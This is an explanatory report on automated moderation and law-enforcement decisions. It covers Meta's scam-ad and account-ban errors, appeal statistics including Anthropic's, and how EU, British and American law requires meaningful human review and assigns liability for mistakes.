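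Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The 92% leaves out scam advertisements that Meta never found. The total can't be compared with the estimate of 15 billion a day, because that estimate counts an advertisement each time someone sees it. A more useful number would be the share of Meta's revenue that comes from scams and other prohibited advertisements, which Meta planned internally to cut from 10.1% in 2024 to 6% by the end of 2026.

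The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles, and Meta disputes the allegations. Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October 2026, after Santa Clara County in California, and was the first state to sue over scam advertisements, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The state alleges that Meta knowingly exposed vulnerable people to fraud while telling the public it worked hard to prevent fraud.

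Meta may well win some of these cases. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) describes a dispute over Section 230, the US law that shields websites from most liability for what other people post. Two financial professionals sued Meta after scammers impersonated them in advertisements, and a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing their case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

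The outcome matters for the threshold because liability would make missed scams expensive for Meta. One internal analysis estimated that European and British rules making Meta responsible for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. If Meta had to repay victims as British banks do, it would have a reason to lower its threshold, and honest advertisers would need better protection from mistakes.

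### Users accused of child exploitation

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta admitted to a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. It would not comment on individual cases, so outsiders can't tell what level of confidence its software assigned to a suspected violation before Meta banned the account.

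In May, Instagram banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, under its child exploitation rules. He appealed, and the BBC understands that in June a human moderator checked the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him.

A 21-year-old woman in Texas lost her account for about two weeks under the same rules. She wondered whether the software had reacted to a photograph of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta hadn't told her which post was the problem, so she couldn't offer her friend's age, which might have settled the matter. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with its press office.

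A wrongful ban does harm even without an accusation of crime. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his support groups for 12 days, and a shop owner in Eindhoven lost clients. Meta could restore the groups and the shop's followers, but an accusation of child sexual exploitation is harder to undo. Ryan feared that the police would "knock on the door". He had some reason to, because American companies must report apparent child abuse material, and restoring an account doesn't withdraw a report. Someone in his position also can't easily ask a friend or an employer for help without repeating the accusation. The accusation threatens the career of a teacher, or of the woman in Texas, who hopes to represent children as a lawyer.

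The harm a mistaken suspension does therefore depends on the reason the platform gives, not only on how long it lasts. A platform could reduce that harm by locking the account at once and telling the user which post it is checking, but not naming a crime until a trained reviewer has confirmed the finding. When it reinstates someone, it should also correct any report it has made to the authorities. Companies can do this, as Amazon did when it retracted more than a million reports.

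Meta (2026) announced on 4 December that it had removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images. If 9% of those removals were mistakes, roughly the rate Meta reports for posts, it removed about 160,000 accounts whose owners had blackmailed nobody.

### Nine mistakes in every hundred removals

Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines precision as the share of content removals that were correct, so these figures don't cover banned accounts or rejected advertisements.

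Meta said that about one in ten of its removals in the third quarter of 2025 was wrong, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The second figure is much smaller because it measures the same mistakes against all posts, nearly all of which are harmless. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* (Nightingale) reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total.

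Meta is replacing many of its human moderators with newer AI systems, which it says make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If people were wrong in ten removals out of a hundred, the AI would be wrong in about nine. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams have lost half their staff. Both accounts could be right, because average accuracy can improve while decisions in one language get worse.

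Automation can also repeat a single fault across a whole platform. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. In the autumn of 2026, Meta restricted accounts belonging to the Brazilian president's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida, and each time blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Prominent users can get a company's attention quickly, but a Calgary DJ whose business account Instagram had flagged for child exploitation was still waiting for an answer to his appeal after about 130 days, according to CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*.

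### Reasons and complaints under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act allows platforms to remove content and suspend accounts automatically, and its main safeguards apply after they do so. Article 17 requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons, which covers the facts behind the decision, the rule the platform applied, whether it used automated means, and how to object. Platforms don't have to give this statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as thousands of fake shops run by the same operator.

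Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't rely on automation alone to decide the complaint, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. The user can also go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, or to court.

Automated removal followed by human review of disputed cases works well for scams, because software can act before more people lose money. It works less well for accusations of serious crime, because the user has already suffered much of the harm by the time anyone reads the complaint. If a moderator confirms the flag in ten seconds, the decision is also arguably no longer "solely" automated.

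Users outside Europe may not get human review even when they appeal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that AI often handles appeals as well. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, upheld a permanent ban in June 2026 in its first case about a disabled account, but raised concerns about due process in its *Multiple Case Decision* (2026). According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, the Board criticised a lack of human oversight even on appeals over long-standing, widely followed accounts. It also proposed a dashboard that would show users their violations and the part AI had played.

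Platforms often don't send evidence to the EU's independent dispute bodies. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts from April 2025 to March 2026, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). When a platform sends nothing, the centre decides for the user by default. Its decisions aren't binding, so a user who wins may still not get the account back. The centre also doesn't take cases about child sexual abuse material, so some of the users with the most to lose can't appeal to it.

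Making default decisions binding would give platforms a strong reason to send the evidence. It would also restore many accounts that deserved suspension, since the centre sided with the platform in about two thirds of the suspensions it could examine. Regulators could instead fine platforms for each file they fail to send, which would encourage compliance without restoring scammers' accounts.

### What appeals leave out

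Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. The table uses figures from the company's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign website that reproduces the company's data.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
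|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Successful appeals may have risen faster because Anthropic's detection became less accurate, its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes, or the kind of account it banned changed. Not all these bans concern suspected crime, because Anthropic also bans users for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country. When OpenAI announced its police referrals, it gave no figure for bans to compare with these.

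Neither percentage in the table is an error rate. Only 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned in early 2026 appealed. If everyone else deserved the ban, the company wrongly banned about 42,000 users. If the others were as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The true number could be anywhere in that range, or outside it if reviewers often reject good appeals. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts won't appeal every ban, which suggests a lower figure, but some innocent users may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, which suggests a higher one.

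Success rates elsewhere vary even more. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 47% of users' appeals after excluding duplicates, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. Of the decisions it could examine, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35% of account suspensions, 52% of content removals, and 59% overall, including refusals to take content down. Users won 88% of the time if its default decisions are included. These differences depend on who complains, what they complain about, and whether the platform sends the evidence, so a platform with a high reversal rate may just have a better appeals process.

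### Auditing a random sample

A platform could measure its error rate through a blind review of a random sample of removals, appealed or not, as a bank could do with its closed alerts. Reviewers would need to see the whole account and, where it mattered, hear from its owner. Some owners won't reply, so the audit should report unresolved cases separately.

If 80 of 1,000 randomly chosen bans were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 6% and 10%. Reviewing the 1,000 bans at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about three months for one employee. Each type of serious accusation needs its own sample. If 1% of bans are for child exploitation, a general sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them.

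The audit should also examine accounts and advertisements that the platform did not remove. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 36 of 45 cases where the platform had left up a suspected scam, but people probably complain about the most obvious scams. A random sample of all advertisements would avoid that problem but might contain few scams, so auditors could sample more of the advertisements that the software scored just below its cut-off and adjust for this when calculating the overall rate.

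The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but it doesn't require them to use a random sample. Very large platforms also have to pay for an independent audit each year, so the auditors could choose the cases themselves. An annual sample could still miss a short-lived fault such as Meta's bug. A daily sample of 100 removals would probably have caught it, because if false positives had doubled, the sample would have contained about 17 mistakes a day instead of nine.

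## Laws that require a person to decide

The Digital Services Act lets a platform act first and hear complaints afterwards. But when software could trigger police action against someone, European law usually requires a person to review the case first. In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what that person must do, in a case about airline passengers.

### Screening every passenger

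Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send the booking records for flights into and out of the EU to a national office called a passenger information unit. The records can show who is travelling together, their route and luggage, and how they paid. The unit's software compares every record with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", travel patterns that officials associate with crime. The European Commission (2020) gives examples, such as luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, or a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose.

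A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, which screens everybody whether or not there is reason to suspect them. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU found a serious interference with privacy and upheld the directive only by reading it narrowly. For example, the software may search only databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for, and the crimes must have some link with air travel.

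In 2019 the software matched 0.59% of passengers, and staff passed 0.11% of passengers on to the police or other authorities after reviewing the matches. Both figures are shares of all passengers, so for every million people screened, the software picked out 5,900 and the staff passed on 1,100. Review therefore removed

(0.59 − 0.11) / 0.59 ≈ 81%

of the matches. In 2018 the shares were 0.25% and 0.04%, and review removed 84%. The Court wrote that "at least five out of six" matches had proved incorrect in those two years. Five out of six is 83%, which is slightly too high for 2019.

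Like the 95% figure for bank alerts, the 81% measures how often staff decided not to pass a match on. It doesn't measure how many of the remaining 1,100 people had done anything wrong. The Commission concluded that the system delivers "targeted results". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, answered that a small number of success stories had to be weighed against the large amount of data processed.

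The reviewers probably did so well because many of the mistakes were easy to check. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who has the same name as someone in a database, which a reviewer can rule out by checking the date of birth. A reviewer has much less information to check when the software has flagged an odd route. The published percentages combine both kinds of match, so they don't show whether review works for the harder kind.

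### What the reviewer has to do

The Court reasoned that automated screening always has a margin of error, because nobody has verified the booking data and the software applies general patterns to individuals. The unit therefore may not pass on a match until a person has reviewed it, and the police may not rely on the software alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone.

The ruling requires more than a routine signature. Each country must give reviewers clear and objective criteria. Reviewers must check for discrimination as well as mistakes, and must hold back a match unless it raises a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The travel patterns must account for facts in the passenger's favour. The unit must document both the automated screening and the human review, and it needs enough staff to do the work. The police must prefer the reviewer's result to the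 software's.

This comes close to meaningful human review because it covers the reviewer's competence and authority and, through staffing, the time available for review. It is weaker on evidence because the Court did not require reviewers to look for information that the software lacked.

A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, at least well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the actual criteria at that stage. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, suggests that the Court has in effect introduced a duty to notify people about matches. Without such a duty, someone searched at the airport may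 never learn that a booking pattern was the reason.

### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The directive calls for criteria that people set in advance. The Court held that this rules out machine learning that can change its own criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program picked out a passenger, the reviewer can't check the reason, and the passenger can't show a court that it was discriminatory.

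This argument is stronger for travel patterns than for names. A reviewer who sees that two passport numbers differ can dismiss a name match without knowing how the software found it. But if a program reports only that someone travels like a smuggler, the reviewer has nothing to check except the reasons for that conclusion.

The ruling is less clear about a model that engineers train once and then freeze. Such a model doesn't rewrite its own criteria, so the Court's first reason wouldn't exclude it, but the second might. The present methods have much room for improvement, since four out of five matches fail review, and excluding a frozen model that made fewer mistakes could harm innocent passengers. A reasonable compromise would allow a frozen model that lists the facts behind each match, if tests showed that reviewers could use those facts to catch its errors.

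### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The passenger ruling applies a broader European rule to one system. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police use of personal data, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country can authorise such decisions by law, but the law must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene.

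Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a similar rule for companies and for public bodies outside law enforcement. It allows a fully automated decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. The preamble includes monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the things a law might authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

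Both articles depend on the word "solely", so an organisation could try to avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European privacy regulators adopted guidelines in 2018 to prevent this. Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. HMRC's temporary staff, who suspended child benefit without seeing the payroll records, would have struggled to meet the last condition.

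The Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the agency would not have been the decision-maker and the lender could not have explained the score.

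The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks, if the banks nearly always close the accounts the company rates as risky. It would be harder to apply to facial recognition, because the ruling concerned a private contract under the GDPR, while police forces come under the directive. But the two articles have similar wording, so a court could reasonably ask how often detectives reject the candidate a search returns, as well as whether a detective signed the form.

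In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking Article 22 and not properly informing its drivers. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the company's software could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022, when there was no human review, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber has appealed.

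The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. That rule is sensible when a driver loses days of income over a suspected fraud that costs Uber a few fares, but it would be a poor one for a bank with three minutes to stop a transfer. Article 22 has no exception for urgent or temporary action, so a bank has to argue that a short hold doesn't significantly affect the customer, or that its contract or a law permits the hold. The first argument gets weaker the longer the hold lasts.

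### The AI Act's rules for police and banks

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates systems according to their purpose. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. For example, police cannot use a program that marks a man as a likely thief because of his age, debts and neighbourhood. They can use software to help assess a suspect if objective and verifiable facts, such as payments from a victim's account, already link that person to a crime.

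Most of the rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems and have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, delayed them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in law enforcement, border management and biometrics. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the same date for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery.

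Article 14 will require the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness may not help much, since a warning did not protect the Italian and German professionals from a biased program's influence. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

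When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric features, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A country can exempt its police and border guards if it considers this requirement disproportionate. The Act doesn't require the two people to have different evidence, so both may mistake the same resemblance for a match.

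Article 26 also forbids police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of a face search in recorded footage. It is debatable whether a decision still rests "solely" on that output once two officers agree that the faces match. Detroit's settlement is clearer, because it expressly rules out a match followed by a lineup as grounds for an arrest warrant.

The Act treats financial fraud more lightly. Software that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that detects financial fraud is not, so a bank's fraud model is exempt from the duties on oversight and record-keeping. That is reasonable for software that only holds payments, but the exemption depends on the software's purpose, not its effect on customers, so it also covers models whose flags close accounts. Customers facing account closure have to rely on the GDPR and, from July 2027, on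 the anti-money-laundering regulation's call for human intervention before a bank ends a relationship.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits as high-risk. That seems to cover a European version of Michigan's MiDAS, but the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so MiDAS, with its fixed logic tree, might not have counted as AI. The GDPR would still have applied, because Article 22 covers automated decisions however simple the program.

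### Britain's safeguards after the decision

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rule on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* generally allows companies to let software make significant decisions alone. Its provisions on these decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Companies must tell the person about the decision and let them give their views on it, have a human intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or biometric data.

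The main practical change is that Britain now permits these automated decisions unless a restriction applies, whereas the EU prohibits them unless an exception applies. In both places, someone affected by a lawful automated decision usually has to ask for human intervention.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* now sets separate rules for automated decisions by the police. A decision that uses a facial recognition match involves biometric data, so software may not make it alone unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises it. This restriction generally does not apply to a decision based only on payment records. The police can withhold the usual safeguards if this is necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

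This reconsideration has the advantage over an appeal that it happens even if the person never hears about the decision. But someone who doesn't know about a decision can't offer an explanation, so the officer who reconsiders it may have only the data that the software used.

The Act contains more than one test of human involvement. For companies and the police, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Under this second test, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never opened the file. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts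 as meaningful involvement in particular cases. They could use this power to demand more from reviewers or to accept a quick sign-off as meaningful.

Much depends on guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under its March 2026 draft, occasional spot checks don't count as meaningful human involvement, and organisations should keep records of what their reviewers did, according to Burges Salmon (2026). Inside Privacy reports that the draft uses a frozen bank account as an example of a decision that may be significant for some people but not for others. Under the draft, an organisation that can't reliably tell the two groups apart should give everyone the safeguards. That is good advice for banks, which rarely know whether a customer needs the frozen money for immediate expenses such as rent. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still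 listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Britain has also reduced what the police must log. Under the EU directive, logs of who consulted or disclosed personal data must make it possible to establish the reason, date and time (EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016)). British police have not had to record the reason since August 2025 (the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025)). The government said this would save a great deal of police time. An officer who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity is unlikely to record that reason, but a recorded reason is more useful when the officer has made an honest mistake. If a detective had noted "same build as the woman in the video", a defence lawyer could have compared the note with the video.

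### American rules

The United States has no general federal law governing when police may act on software's output. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets conditions for federal agencies' use of AI. Agencies must treat AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. They must test these systems before using them, train the operators and ensure human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system. The memorandum doesn't bind state or local police, who make most American arrests, so it would not have helped Angela Lipps in Fargo.

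Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition requires meaningful human review of decisions with legal effects, and defines it as review by trained people who have "the authority to alter the decision". An officer who has completed the training and can reject a match meets this definition even with only two photographs to compare. The law makes up for some of this weakness by barring police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, and by requiring them to tell a defendant about the search before trial. Maryland's 2024 law similarly requires additional evidence obtained independently of the match.

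Virginia passed a broader rule in 2025 that requires the responsible judge or official to make decisions on bail, prosecution, sentencing and parole. It also lets a defendant challenge an AI tool's recommendation in the same way as other evidence. The rule prevents a court from handing a decision to software, but a judge can still comply by simply agreeing with the recommendation.

California has concentrated on records. Since January 2026, officers who use generative AI to help write a police report must disclose this in the report and sign to confirm that they reviewed it. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage the tool processed. Prosecutors and judges often rely on the officer's report, as they seem to have done in Fargo, so a preserved draft could help the defence find where an error entered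 the case.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the face search that had identified him, including information about the software's error rates. The information came too late to keep him out of custody, but it allowed an expert to examine how the match was made.

### Who pays for a mistake

| Rules | Who answers for an error | What they must record | How a person can contest the result |
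|---|---|---|---|
| EU passenger screening | The national authorities, who may owe compensation | The screening and the human review | In court, with access to the grounds and evidence |
| EU police directive | The police force or other authority that controls the data | Who consulted or disclosed data, when and why | A complaint to the regulator or a court case |
| GDPR | The company or agency that controls the data, through fines and compensation | Enough to show that it complied | By asking for a human decision, complaining or suing |
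| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The maker and the user of the system, mainly through fines | Automatic logs, including who verified a biometric match | A complaint to the regulator, or a request for an explanation |
| British police rules | The police force | Who consulted or disclosed data and when | By asking for human intervention, unless an exemption applies |
| American rules | The city or officer, through a civil rights lawsuit | Depends on the state | At trial, on appeal or in a lawsuit |

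The AI Act requires the most detailed logs in the table. For a remote biometric search, they must record which database the software searched, which image led to the match and who verified it. But the organisation may delete them after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail over a face match, and in that time such logs could have been deleted before his lawyers asked for them. Police should keep the logs until the case and any appeals have ended.

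A right to compensation is also limited. Under European data protection law, the claimant must show that someone broke the rules and that this caused the harm. If the police followed those rules but still detained the wrong person, the claimant can't get compensation under data protection law, though some countries compensate wrongful detention separately. In the United States, an officer is immune from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. A city doesn't have that immunity, but the claimant must usually show that its policy or custom caused the violation.

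Referrals divide responsibility further, because the company answers for a mistaken report and the police answer for the arrest. Each can then blame the other for the harm. The SCHUFA ruling treats the source of a score as a decision-maker when others rely heavily on the score. Courts could apply the same idea to liability and make the company pay part of the damages if it knew that the police usually acted on its reports without checking them.

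The victim might also sue the software's maker under new EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The rules cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. They don't cover lost liberty or lost wages alone, so someone who spent a week in a cell and lost their job because of a defective face search, but suffered none of the covered harms, would have no claim under them.
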